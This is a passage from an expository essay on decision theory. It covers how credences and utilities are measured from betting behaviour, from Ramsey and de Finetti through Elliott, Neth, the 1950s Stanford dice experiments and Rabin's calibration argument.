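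The algebra is the same as for the swap test, because the two better prizes have equal utility and so do the two worse ones. An indifferent subject therefore has credence one half. Elliott compares differences in value in the same way. He takes Ramsey's pair of coin bets and replaces each outcome with one of equal value that is consistent with the condition for getting it. The two bets may even use different propositions of credence one half. His outcomes can be complete worlds, because nobody has to imagine getting a world in which the coin lands heads on condition that it lands tails.

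Elliott replaces Ramsey's first axiom with the assumption that there are enough outcomes of equal value. For any two worlds, there must be a proposition in which the subject has credence one half that is true in some world equal in value to the first and false in some world equal in value to the second. Either of these may be the original world. It follows that every level of value includes at least two worlds such that some proposition with credence one half is true in one and false in the other.

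Elliott defends this by imagining a world much like ours where, long ago and far away, someone tossed a fair coin and it landed heads. Nobody bet on it or paid any attention, and it had no important effects. A second world is the same except that the coin landed tails. A subject with no intrinsic interest in coins would plausibly value the two worlds equally. Elliott's assumption is weaker and easier to believe than Ramsey's because the toss may still matter enormously to the subject in other worlds, which neutrality would not allow.

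The assumption could still fail, because some world might be uniquely good or bad. Elliott expects this to be rare, and thinks it would make some differences in value impossible to compare but leave the rest unaffected. He suggests someone could probably prove a weaker theorem for such cases, which would give ranges for some utilities and credences. He also assumes that for every bet there is some outcome exactly as good, which requires infinitely many outcomes, and he acknowledges that nobody can think through a world in all its detail. These idealizations affect Ramsey's method too.

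Elliott proves that, given these assumptions and a few others, a subject's preferences determine a unique credence for every proposition, and utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. One of the others is Ramsey's requirement that the ratio defining a credence be the same whichever outcomes we use to find it.

These credences need not obey the laws of probability. The axioms allow a subject to have a higher credence in "p and q" than in p. If the subject also doesn't care about the order in which a bet lists its prizes, his credences in p and not-p add up to 1. A further condition ensures that a proposition never gets a lower credence than one that entails it. Elliott considers this flexibility an advantage, because ordinary people's credences probably don't obey all the laws of probability. But Ramsey wanted to show that anyone whose beliefs we can measure has credences that obey those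 laws, which this theorem doesn't show.

### Subjects who do not maximize expected utility

Elliott's theorem still assumes that the subject values two-prize bets by their expected utility. The best-known evidence that people depart from expected utility is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, you can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, you can have an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

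No utilities can make both of these choices maximize expected utility. Let nothing have utility 0. The second choice implies that

0.10 × u($5 million) > 0.11 × u($1 million).

Adding 0.89 × u($1 million) to both sides makes the gamble in the first choice better than the certain million, which contradicts the first choice.

Consider a subject with the example subject's credence and utility, who squares the chance of getting the better prize. He values a bet at

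u(worse prize) + (credence in the better prize)² × [u(better prize) − u(worse prize)].

With more than two prizes, he starts with the utility of the worst and adds each step up in utility to the next prize, multiplied by the square of his chance of getting at least that prize. He makes the popular choices in Allais's problem. In the first choice, $1 million for certain has a utility of 1,000 for him, and the gamble is worth about 992. In the second, the chance of $1 million is worth about 12 and the chance of $5 million about 22.

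A ticket that pays him $100 if E happens is worth 0.49 × 10 = 4.9 to him, so he prices it at $24.01. Ramsey's swap test still works on him. As Neth points out, someone who is indifferent about which side of a bet carries the better prize must give the two sides equal weight, and the squares of two chances are equal only if the chances are equal. The observer therefore correctly finds a coin that the subject gives credence one half. The observer goes wrong in the next step, when using the coin to find midpoint prizes, because the subject gives the better prize a weight of only 0.25, the square of one half.

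| Coin flip between | Sure prize he finds equally good | Utility the observer assigns it | Its actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $100 | $6.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $6.25 and $100 | $19.14 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| $19.14 and $100 | $33.42 | 0.875 | 0.58 |
| $19.14 and $33.42 | $22.34 | 0.8125 | 0.47 |
| $22.34 and $33.42 | $24.90 | 0.84375 | 0.50 |

Utilities run from 0 for nothing to 1 for $100. The price of $24.01 falls between $22.34 and $24.90, and if the observer keeps halving the interval, the credence comes out at about 0.84 instead of 0.70. If the observer somehow knew the agent's actual utilities, the formula would give 0.49, the weight the agent gives to E rather than his credence in it.

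The further check from the previous section reveals the error. The observer's scale puts the quarter point at $0.39 and the three-quarter point at $19.14. The midpoint between them should be $6.25 again, but the agent gives $2.44.

This check won't detect every risk-weighting subject. Suppose another man has the same credence and utility, but gives a better prize of chance p the weight p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]. A chance of one half then gets a weight of one half, so all his midpoints are correct. He gives E a weight of 0.49 / 0.58, and Ramsey's method again puts his credence in E at 0.84. It puts his credence in not-E at 0.16, so the two add up to 1. To detect his risk weighting, the observer needs at least three events. If he thinks three events equally likely and is certain that exactly one will happen, the method puts his credence in each at 0.20, for a total of 0.60.

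### Counting lottery tickets

Neth's *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* extends the swap test from two events to many. The observer uses a lottery with ten tickets, exactly one of which will win. For every pair of tickets, he offers the subject a choice between $100 if the first wins and $100 if the second wins. If the subject is always indifferent, he thinks all ten tickets equally likely to win, so his credence that one of the first seven will win is 0.70. The observer then offers him a choice between $100 if E happens and $100 if one of the first seven tickets wins. Both bets are worth 4.9 to the subject who squares his chances, so he is indifferent, and the observer correctly reads his credence in E as 0.70.

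The man with the other risk function is also indifferent between these two bets. The comparison works for anyone who gives more weight to more likely events, whatever the exact weights, and the observer doesn't need to know any utilities. If a credence falls between two numbers of tickets, a lottery with more tickets gives closer bounds.

An observer who knows the subject's utilities can also use the lottery to measure the risk function. For the man who squares his chances, a bet on seven of the ten tickets has a weight of 0.49, and a bet on six has a weight of 0.36. If he later values a bet on another event as though its weight were 0.36, his credence in that event is 0.60. Mapping the whole function this way would take infinitely many bets.

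Ramsey's coin flips don't give the utilities of such a subject, but Neth notes that a similar method does. It works if the better prize is always on the same side of the coin. Suppose the tails prize is either nothing or $1, and we ask the man who squares his chances how large the heads prize must be to make up for losing the $1. He says that $49 on heads with nothing on tails is as good as $16 on heads with $1 on tails, and that $100 with nothing is as good as $49 with $1. Both increases in the heads prize make up for the same loss on tails, with the same weights, so the step in utility from $16 to $49 must equal the step from $49 to $100. It does, since his utilities for the three prizes are 4, 7 and 10.

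### Belief from comparisons alone

Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, does not assume that the subject follows risk-weighted expected utility theory either. People sometimes choose options that any standard theory rejects. In a study by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete, one lottery gave a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12, and another gave an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12. Most subjects chose the second, although the first gives at least as high a chance of winning any given amount or more, and for some amounts a higher chance. People may also be unable to compare some options, such as a career as a doctor and one as a rock star. Neth thinks such people still have credences that we can measure.

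The method uses only bets that share the same two prizes. If a subject would rather have the better prize depend on X than on Y, he thinks X more likely than Y. Savage had this idea, but Neth needs much weaker conditions to turn the comparisons into numbers.

| What the subject must do | Who fails |
|---|---|
| Prefer some outcome to some other | A Zen monk who is indifferent to everything |
| Rank the events the same way whatever the prizes | Someone who bets $1 on X over Y but $2 on Y over X |
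| Rank every pair of same-prize bets consistently | Someone with no view on whether life on Mars is more likely than rain tomorrow |
| Like a certain prize at least as much as a chance of it, and a chance of it at least as much as the worse prize for certain | Someone who enjoys the thrill of gambling |
| Keep the same preference between two bets when both also pay out on some further event | Someone who avoids unknown chances, as in Daniel Ellsberg's experiments |
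| Divide the possibilities finely enough that adding any one piece to a less likely event never makes it catch up with a more likely one | Anyone who considers only finitely many possibilities |

The first five conditions hold exactly when the subject's comparisons have the basic structure of a probability ordering. The sixth ensures that exactly one probability function matches them. Neth constructs this function by dividing the possibilities into n equally likely events and finding the largest number k of them that are together no more likely than E. As n grows, k/n approaches the subject's credence in E. For the example subject, k/n is 5/8 when n is 8 and 44/64, or about 0.69, when n is 64.

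The last condition is demanding. Savage defended a similar one by observing that we could toss a coin, fair or not, so many times that any particular sequence of heads and tails becomes extremely unlikely. Neth regards the condition as necessary for measuring precise credences, not for having beliefs. Ramsey needed outcomes with very fine gradations of value, whereas Neth needs very fine gradations of likelihood but only two outcomes, so the method would work even for a subject who could distinguish only good from bad.

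Another benefit is that decision theory can then advise such a subject. If we can find someone's credences only by assuming that she already maximizes expected utility, there is no point in telling her to do so. Suppose Ann will draw a marble from an urn and would rather win $1 on red than on black. We can infer that she thinks red more likely. She must now choose between two tickets that both pay $2 on yellow. One also pays $1 on red, and the other also pays $1 on black. We can advise her to take the ticket that pays on red, even if she would otherwise choose the other.

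All of these comparisons assume that a prize is worth the same whichever event occurs. The subject with credence 0.40 in heads, for whom heads makes money worth 1.5 times as much, is indifferent between $100 on heads and $100 on tails, so Neth's method would imply that he considers heads and tails equally likely. Elliott's adjusted prizes solve this problem too. Offered $44.44 on heads or $100 on tails, he prefers tails, as would anyone with his credence and values who gives more weight to more likely events, whatever their risk function. But the observer must first ask him which sum, if the coin lands heads, is as good as $100 if it lands tails, so some of the evidence must come from his comparisons of whole situations, not only from his choices between bets.

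## The Stanford experiment: looking for a neutral event in the laboratory

In 1954, three researchers at Stanford University set out to find an event that would pass Ramsey's swap test with people betting real money. Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes were philosophers who had never run an experiment, so they recruited Sidney Siegel, who was completing a doctorate in psychology. The three hoped to improve on a Harvard experiment that had measured utility by assuming that the subjects believed the odds they were told. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes reported the work in full in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955) and presented it again in the book *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach* (1957).

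### Utility from stated odds

Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, had ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard play a version of poker dice. As Moscati describes the rules in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, the player saw a poker hand, a prize, and the true odds of beating the hand with a roll of five dice. He could decline or roll, winning the prize if he beat the hand and losing 5¢ if he did not.

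The experimenters gave declining a utility of 0 and losing 5¢ a utility of −1. They repeated the offers and looked for the prize at which a player accepted half the time, which they took as indifference. At that prize,

credence × u(prize) − (1 − credence) = 0,

so u(prize) = (1 − credence) / credence. They put the stated chance in place of the credence. A hand that the player had one chance in six of beating therefore gave a prize of utility 5, and seven hands gave seven points on the player's utility curve.

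They obtained curves for all but one player. As players' winnings grew, an extra cent tended to be worth less and less to the students and more and more to the Guardsmen. The Harvard Crimson reported that the students insisted on fair odds, while the Guardsmen would bet without them.

Each hand gives one equation with two unknowns, the utility of the prize and the player's credence that he will beat the hand. Suppose a player is indifferent to a one-in-six hand when the prize is 30¢. On Mosteller and Nogee's reading, 30¢ has utility 5 for him. Someone who values cents one for one would give that utility to 25¢, so the player seems to value extra winnings at less than one for one. But a player who values cents one for one and has credence 1/7 in beating the hand is also indifferent at 30¢, since 1/7 × 30 = 6/7 × 5. Because each hand has its own odds, we could explain any seven indifference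 prizes with linear utility by choosing a suitable credence for each hand.

Mosteller and Nogee recognised this. They remarked, as Davidson and colleagues note, that it might be just as plausible to assume that players value money in proportion to its amount and to compute their credences from the same data. The psychologists Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta had made that assumption in 1948, and found that people bet on a chance of 0.25 as if it were 0.195. The choices in these experiments could not show which assumption was right.

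### Dice marked ZOJ and ZEJ

The Stanford group found that they couldn't assume a credence of one half even for a coin toss. In pilot studies they offered bets on heads or tails, on odd or even numbers on a die, and on whether two coins would match. In each bet, most subjects preferred one side. With the single coin, Moscati writes, they often preferred heads. They may have thought heads more likely, or a prize may have been worth more to them if it came with heads. Either way, the experimenters could not use the coin to measure utility.

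They then had dice made with nonsense syllables on the faces. One die had ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, a second had WUH and XEQ, and a third had QUG and QUJ. Earlier research had found that people associate almost nothing with such syllables, so the experimenters hoped nobody would favour one over another. Siegel's wife later credited him with the idea, though Moscati found no evidence for or against this.

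For the main experiment, they recruited nineteen male students who had asked the university's employment service for casual work at a dollar an hour. Each received $2 for a two-hour session of gambling and could keep whatever he had at the end. If he lost it all, he would have to spend the remaining time stapling for no pay. The experimenters had privately promised the service that no subject would average less than $2.

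Each subject first took the swap test. He had to choose one of the two bets, so picking ZOJ when the bets were equally good would not have shown a preference. The experimenters therefore made one bet a cent better than the other and checked whether he took it. In a typical session, two of the offers were:

- 10¢ on WUH and 4¢ on XEQ, or 3¢ on WUH and 10¢ on XEQ;
- 5¢ on WUH and 10¢ on XEQ, or 10¢ on WUH and 4¢ on XEQ.

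The first bet is a cent better in both offers, but it puts the 10¢ on WUH in one and on XEQ in the other. A subject who takes the first bet both times can't think either syllable much likelier than the other. If he values every cent equally, his credence in WUH must be between 6/13 and 6/11 (about 0.46 to 0.55). All nineteen subjects passed this test with all three dice, although the experimenters treated the first few answers of anyone who seemed confused as practice.

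The experimenters took further precautions to keep subjects' credence at one half. If a syllable came up three times in a row, most subjects temporarily thought it less likely to come up again. Some began to favour a syllable because it had appeared beside attractive prizes. The experimenters therefore changed dice after every toss and varied at random which syllable won. Winning or losing streaks also affected how subjects bet, so after the opening test each subject made all his choices before rolling for any of them.

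Ramsey took it as an axiom that there is an ethically neutral proposition with credence one half. Davidson and his colleagues treated this as a hypothesis about each subject that the subject's choices could refute. They needed only a die for which the syllables on its faces made no difference to how a student valued a few cents, a condition much like the relative neutrality that Sobel later suggested.

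The test supports neutrality only for prizes of roughly the size it used, which in a typical session ran from a loss of 11¢ to a gain of 17¢. It would also miss a syllable that made every prize worth more, but only if the subject thought that syllable less likely, by just enough to cancel the difference. The meaningless labels make this less of a worry, because it is hard to see why anyone would value a cent more if it came with ZOJ.

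### Six equally spaced amounts of money

With this event, the experimenters could measure utility without knowing any other credence. They gave a loss of 4¢ utility −1 and a gain of 6¢ utility +1. They then looked for four more amounts, here called c, d, f and g, by finding when a subject was indifferent between two options:

1. 6¢ or c on the die, and a sure loss of 4¢, which gives u(c) = −3.
2. d or c, and 6¢ or a loss of 4¢, which gives u(d) = 3.
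3. d or f, and 6¢ or c, which gives u(f) = −5.
4. g or f, and 6¢ or a loss of 4¢, which gives u(g) = 5.

Subjects almost never changed their choice when they saw the same offer again, so the experimenters could not define indifference as choosing each option half the time. Instead they looked for the point at which a subject switched from one bet to the other. To find the lower bound on f for the first subject, they offered him 12¢ on one syllable and x on the other, against 6¢ and a loss of 11¢. He took the first bet when x was a loss of 16¢ or 17¢ and refused it when x was a loss of 18¢ or 20¢, so they set the bound at a loss of 18¢.

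The table gives results for three of the subjects and, for comparison, two hypothetical people. One of these two values cents one for one, and the other is the example subject whose total wealth is $2.

| Subject | Amount with utility −5 | Utility −3 | Utility 3 | Utility 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values cents one for one | −24¢ | −14¢ | 16¢ | 26¢ |
| Example subject, holding $2 | −23.25¢ | −13.75¢ | 16.25¢ | 26.75¢ |
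| Subject 1 | −18¢ to −15¢ | −11¢ to −10¢ | 11¢ to 12¢ | 14¢ to 18¢ |
| Subject 8 | −25¢ to −21¢ | −14¢ to −13¢ | 14¢ to 17¢ | 23¢ to 28¢ |
| Subject 9 | −35¢ to −29¢ | −12¢ to −11¢ | 16¢ to 18¢ | 43¢ to 50¢ |

For Subject 1, going from a gain of 6¢ to one of 11¢ or 12¢ was worth as much as going from a loss of 4¢ to a gain of 6¢.

### Checks on the scale

Any subject would have produced some set of amounts, so the amounts alone aren't evidence that he had a utility scale. To test whether he did, the experimenters used the new amounts to remeasure earlier ones. If u(f) is −5, a bet between 6¢ and f should be as good as a bet between −4¢ and c. They made this check on c before looking for g, and made three more checks afterwards. Davidson and colleagues criticised Mosteller and Nogee for having no such systematic check.

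The man who values money one for one but squares his credence would have passed the first three checks and failed the last. His amounts would have been −10.67¢, −7.33¢, 16¢ and 26¢. In the last check, the experimenter would have offered him a bet between winning 26¢ and losing 4¢, and looked for the amount that, paired with 16¢, made an equally good bet. That amount should be 6¢, but for him it would have been a loss of about 1¢.

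A check succeeded if the new bounds contained the old ones, so wide new bounds made the checks easier to pass. Errors accumulated because each amount depended on earlier ones. For one subject, the amount with utility −5 could be anything from a loss of 18¢ to a loss of 7¢.

The experimenters also adjusted c for a third of the subjects. The first question compares a gamble with a sure loss, so a taste for gambling would distort c and everything that depends on it. When the check on c failed in a way that suggested such a taste, they moved c by a cent and started again. They had to do this twice for one subject. The check on c is weak evidence for these subjects, because the experimenters adjusted c until the check passed. They left out every later check that involved a sure amount.

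### Fifteen subjects out of nineteen

Fifteen subjects passed the checks, and twelve of them had utility curves that were not straight lines. According to Moscati's summary of the 1957 book, ten subjects valued each extra cent won more as their winnings grew, and each extra cent lost hurt them more as their losses grew. Two showed the opposite pattern, and the other three were consistent with valuing every cent equally.

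The table shows that the shape of these curves had little to do with getting richer. The example subject's square-root utility is strongly curved over hundreds of dollars, but almost straight when he has $2 and bets a few cents. The curves for Subjects 1 and 9 were much further from straight. Some of the differences between subjects may come from the procedure, since each subject's answers determined which offers he saw next. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that every subject might have received a different set.

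They measured eight subjects again after anything from a few days to several weeks, and two of these a third time. Moscati, working from the book, gives the number as ten. In the 1955 account, three subjects repeated their first results exactly. Comparing the sessions gave 48 pairs of bounds, of which 23 were identical and 42 at least overlapped. Four of the six failures came from one subject, a foreign student who had some difficulty with English, and the other two missed overlapping by a cent. Overlap is a lenient standard, though, since one subject's range for utility −5 counts as a success despite moving from between −21¢ and −13¢ to between −29¢ and −18¢.

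The experimenters gave no utility curve to the four subjects who failed. Two had been reluctant to gamble with their pay, and the experimenters later thought it had been a mistake to persuade them. The other two were very tense, asked for advice and seemed to know that they were choosing erratically. Davidson and colleagues held that a failed check discredits the whole pattern of a subject's answers, so they did not keep the consistent answers either. Ramsey took the same view of subjects who break his consistency axioms.

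### Measuring a credence of one quarter

Once the experimenters knew the subjects' utilities, they could measure a credence they had not fixed in advance. They made a die that could land on only four sides, each with its own syllable, and asked seven of these subjects to bet on one side against the other three.

Suppose each cent is worth the same to a subject, and he must choose between two bets. In the first, he gets 16¢ if the chosen side comes up and x if it does not. In the second, he loses 14¢ if it comes up and wins 6¢ if it does not. If he is indifferent when x is a loss of 4¢, his credence in that side is 0.25. If he is indifferent when x is a loss of 1¢, his credence is about 0.19. For the real subjects, the experimenters used each one's measured utilities instead of cents.

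They repeated the measurement with three sets of prizes, because Ramsey required the ratio that defines a credence to be the same whatever the prizes. For five of the seven subjects, the three ranges overlapped. The overlaps were 0.23 to 0.27, 0.19 to 0.21, 0.17 to 0.18, 0.13 to 0.23 and 0.21 to 0.24. The average of their midpoints is 0.206, below the true chance of 0.25. For the other two subjects, no single number fitted all three results.

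We can't be sure that these numbers are credences. A subject whose risk function distorts every chance except one half could believe a side's chance is 0.25, give it a weight of 0.20 in his decisions, and still pass every check. Measuring all four sides might have revealed the distortion, since four values of 0.206 add up to only 0.82. The experimenters measured only one side and assumed that the credences in an event and its opposite add up to 1. They deliberately did not assume that credences in separate events always add, because some experimental evidence suggested that people's choices violate this.

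### Beyond a few cents

Davidson and Marschak (1958) noted in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* that people do not always repeat a choice, even when the circumstances seem the same. Davidson and colleagues attributed their own subjects' steady choices mainly to the simplicity of the bets, and conceded that Mosteller and Nogee's definition of indifference would be better where experimenters have less control.

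Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, tried prizes other than money. According to Moscati, they offered seven music students gambles for classical records. Many of the choices were circular: a student preferred one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, probably because the records seemed too similar. Without a consistent ranking of the prizes, it was hard to measure utility.

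Economists who reviewed the Stanford results doubted that the results would hold for larger sums. In 1961, Suppes himself called such studies "entirely too fragile in relation to the massive claims sometimes made for utility theory" and said that researchers needed to measure utility in settings where people make important decisions. He predicted that government and industry would soon do so, but they did not. In the 1960s, economists lost interest in measuring utility by experiment.

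## De Finetti's small stakes

The Stanford experimenters had to map a student's utilities before they could measure any of his credences. Bruno de Finetti hoped to skip that step. If the stakes are small compared with what the subject owns, his utility for money is effectively linear over the range of the stakes, and an observer can read his credence from the price he puts on the bet.

De Finetti and Ramsey worked independently. According to Donald Gillies's *The subjective theory* (2000), de Finetti had a complete account by April 1928 and began publishing it in 1930, a year before Ramsey's essay appeared in print. De Finetti seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937.

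### One price for buying and selling

The main statement of the proposal is de Finetti's 1937 essay *La prévision* (*Foresight*). The subject names a price q per dollar of payout for a ticket that pays if E happens. The other party then chooses the stake S and whether the subject must buy or sell a ticket that pays S if E happens, at a price of q × S. The subject's credence in E is the q he names.

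The bettor must name a price without knowing whether he will buy or sell at it, which is meant to keep him honest. If he knew he would be buying, he would name a low price, and if he knew he would be selling, a high one. Gillies compares him to a share dealer who must say what a share is worth without knowing whether the customer wants to buy or sell, but admits that real dealers quote two prices.

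Berkovitz notes in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti in 1937 called it "trivial and obvious" that bets reveal a person's probabilities. De Finetti stated his assumption about money more openly in *Theory of Probability*, published in Italian in 1970 and in English in 1974. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, report it as the "hypothesis of rigidity", which says that an observer can, for practical purposes, ignore the curve in the subject's utility as long as the payoffs are small. Angelini and Maturo (2016), in *The Monetary Scale and the Scale of Utility*, call it "rigidity in the face of risk" and contrast it with risk aversion. A perfectly rigid subject with credence 0.70 in E places a value of exactly 70 cents on a bet that pays a dollar if E happens.

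De Finetti regarded precise numerical degrees of belief as a fiction that makes the mathematics possible, and he warned that the conclusions would be no more precise than the measurements.

### Why the prices must obey the laws of probability

A set of prices is *coherent* if no opponent can choose stakes that make the subject lose whatever happens. De Finetti showed that prices are coherent exactly when they obey the laws of probability. Gillies proves this for each law in turn, using only elementary algebra.

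If exactly one of several events must happen, their prices have to add up to 1. If they add up to more, the opponent sells the subject a ticket on each event, as with the man who gave up 120 units to receive 100. If they add up to less, the opponent buys all the tickets from the subject.

The multiplication law needs a conditional bet like Ramsey's, which is called off unless some condition holds. Suppose bad weather may prevent a football match. The subject gives a price of 0.80 for the match taking place and 0.50 for a home win given that it does. By the law, his price for a home win should be 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, but he gives 0.50. The opponent then arranges three bets.

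| The subject's bet | Home win | Match played, no home win | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys $100 on a home win for $50 | +$50 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Sells $100 on a home win, given a match, for $50 | −$50 | +$50 | $0 |
| Sells $50 on the match taking place for $40 | −$10 | −$10 | +$40 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

If he had priced a home win below 0.40, the opponent would have reversed all three bets.

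Conversely, no opponent can guarantee a gain against someone whose prices obey the laws of probability. If we weight the opponent's gain in each possible case by the subject's own probability for that case, the sum is zero, because each bet is fair at the subject's prices. The gains therefore cannot all be positive.

This argument requires small stakes because it assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the subject. Diecidue and Wakker (2002) name this assumption, linear utility, as the argument's main restriction and call it reasonable when little money is involved. The total stake must also stay small when the opponent combines bets. A thousand small tickets on the same event amount to one large bet, and a subject who would buy the first at 0.70 may refuse the last at that price.

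### How large the error is

Suppose a subject has credence p in E and owns w dollars. If he pays x for a ticket that pays S, he ends up with w − x + S if E happens and w − x if it doesn't. The highest price he will pay satisfies

p × u(w − x + S) + (1 − p) × u(w − x) = u(w).

For a gain or loss g that is small compared with w,

u(w + g) ≈ u(w) + u′(w) × g + ½ × u″(w) × g².

Here u′ is the value of an extra dollar, and u″ is the rate at which that value changes as wealth grows. Write r for −u″(w) / u′(w), which economists call absolute risk aversion. It measures how quickly, in proportion, an extra dollar loses value as the subject gets richer. Putting the two outcomes into the first equation and dividing by u′(w) gives

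p × S − x ≈ ½ × r × [p × (S − x)² + (1 − p) × x²].

Since x is already close to p × S, the bracket is close to p × (1 − p) × S². Dividing by S gives the price per dollar of stake:

x / S ≈ p − ½ × r × S × p × (1 − p).

The last term is the error, and it shrinks in proportion to the stake. When the subject sells a ticket instead of buying it, the error is the same size but raises the price.

For someone who values money by its square root, r is 1 / (2w). With credence 0.70, the error is about 0.05 times the ratio of stake to wealth. The example subject has $10,000, and the table shows the exact prices at which he would buy or sell tickets on E.

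| Ticket pays | Buys for at most | Sells for at least | Price per dollar of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $69.95 | $70.05 | 0.70 either way |
| $1,000 | $695 | $705 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| $10,000 | $6,333 | $7,441 | 0.63 to 0.74 |

With the $100 ticket, an observer gets the bettor's credence almost exactly. The error stays below 0.01 for stakes of up to a sixth of the bettor's wealth. When the stake equals his wealth, the reading is 0.63 if he buys and 0.74 if he sells. The gap between the two shows the observer that something is wrong. Their average, 0.69, is close to the credence because the errors nearly cancel.

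If he starts with nothing, he can't buy a ticket, and his certainty equivalent stays at 49% of the prize even for a one-cent ticket, because every prize is large compared with his wealth. Whether a sum of money is small therefore depends on how much he already has.

Another option is to keep the larger stakes and correct the price for the subject's risk aversion. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, note that theorists commonly ask for either strong extra assumptions or a "calibrating adjustment" of this sort. But the adjustment requires knowing r, and learning r from the subject's bets runs into the circularity Ramsey had to avoid.

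### Stakes large enough to notice

Ramsey knew that small stakes would reduce the effect of curved utility, but he objected that they would bring in "the new factor of reluctance to bother about trifles". Someone who stands to win a cent may name whatever number comes to mind.

Gillies replies that the observer can choose a stake too small to harm the subject financially but large enough to make him think. He adds that we should assume the subject cooperates, since an unwilling subject would spoil any method. The figures above support Gillies, at least for people with some savings. Suppose the man with $10,000 carelessly says 0.60 when his credence is 0.70. By his own credence, he can expect to lose up to ten cents per dollar of stake. That is up to a tenth of a cent on a one-cent ticket and up to $10 on a $100 ticket. On the $100 ticket, the error from his curved utility is only about five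 cents.

De Finetti put the method into practice by having his students name prices for the results of Italian football matches. He also invited the university porter, who, according to Gillies, nearly always did best because he knew the most about football. A student's price could still reflect something other than belief, but a student could at least name one in an afternoon, whereas Ramsey's method begins with a ranking of all possible courses of the world, which Gillies calls "pure fantasy".

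### Caution that does not shrink with the stakes

The error formula assumes that the subject is cautious only because his utility for wealth is curved, so he should show hardly any caution over modest sums. If the example subject has $10,000 and believes a coin is fair, he will pay $49.94 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. He would pay as little as $45 only if he had $125 or less.

The economist Matthew Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that the difficulty does not depend on the square root. He assumed only that the subject maximises expected utility and that no extra dollar is worth more to her than the one before. In one of his examples, a woman would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth.

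If we measure her utility so that losing $100 lowers it by 100 units, her refusal of the bet means that winning $110 raises it by less than 100 units. She would also refuse the bet if she were $110 richer, so the next $110 is worth at most ten elevenths as much to her as the first. Each further $110 is likewise worth at most ten elevenths as much as the one before. The sum 100 + 100 × (10/11) + 100 × (10/11)² + … never exceeds 1,100, so no prize, however large, is worth more than 1,100 units to her.

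Losing $110 lowers her utility by at least 110 units, and each further loss of $110 lowers it by more than 1.1 times as much as the one before. Nine such losses, $990 in total, lower it by more than 1,490 units. She would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a billion dollars. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so if many people refuse the small bet, the curvature of their utility for wealth is not the reason.

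Diecidue and Wakker cite Rabin for a point in de Finetti's favour. Anyone who maximises the expected utility of wealth and takes sensible risks with large sums must be almost perfectly rigid over small ones. But many people are noticeably cautious over small sums, and their caution may not disappear as the stakes fall.

Loss aversion, which Rabin thought the most likely explanation, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a subject has credence 0.70 in E, and a dollar lost matters twice as much to him as a dollar won. He will buy a one-dollar ticket on E for at most 54 cents, because at that price his expected gain, 0.70 × 46, roughly equals his expected loss counted double, 0.30 × 2 × 54. He will sell one for no less than 82 cents. Both prices stay the same fraction of the stake whether the ticket pays a dollar or a thousand, so the observer can see the gap between them but can't close it by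 making the bets smaller.

Economists have disputed how widely Rabin's result applies. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports a reply by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who say that the absurd conclusion follows only if people value their total wealth, and not if they value the income from each choice separately. Their reply may rescue expected utility, but it would undermine the use of small stakes. A subject who applies a square root to each prize separately, and ignores his savings, behaves like the example subject who starts with nothing. He prices every ticket at 49% of the prize, however rich he is. Giving up expected utility may not remove the puzzle, since Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to other theories of choice.

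### From bets to penalties

De Finetti's view of betting changed. Gillies writes that in 1957 de Finetti still hesitated to join probability and utility in a single theory of decision. In a footnote added to his 1937 essay in 1964, de Finetti wrote that a formulation in terms of expected utility, like Ramsey's, could be better. His 1970 book relied mainly on decision theory and included an account of utility, about which he remained somewhat sceptical. In one of his last papers, from 1981, he rejected the betting approach, saying that betting belongs to the theory of games.

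De Finetti objected to the role of the opponent. Suppose a subject has credence 0.70 in E but suspects that the opponent's credence is 0.90. If he names a price of 0.85, he can expect the opponent to buy. He then collects $85 for a ticket that pays $100 if E is true, which he expects to cost him $70 on average. Letting the opponent choose whether to buy or sell was supposed to make the subject name his true credence, but this works only if he can't guess which the opponent will choose.

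De Finetti therefore preferred a *scoring rule*, which has no opponent. The subject states a number q and pays a penalty proportional to (1 − q)² if E happens and to q² if it doesn't. With credence p, the penalty he expects is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p).

He can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when q = p, so he does best to state his credence. If the penalties are in money, however, the rule still depends on rigidity. The example subject, who has $10,000, states 0.70 when the penalties are at most $100, but 0.65 when they are at most $10,000. He would pay the heavier penalty if E failed to happen, and stating a lower number reduces it.

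De Finetti worried that a subject's opponent or lack of money could distort the price he quotes. If that price defined his credence, it could not be in error, and a man with no money who quoted $49 would simply have credence 0.49. Berkovitz concludes that de Finetti regarded betting as a way to measure opinions that people already hold, although he spoke of an "operational definition".

### What the subject already has at stake

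Kadane and Winkler found a gap in the hypothesis of rigidity that affects even the smallest bets. De Finetti considered only the payments that the observer introduces, but the subject's existing fortune may also depend on E.

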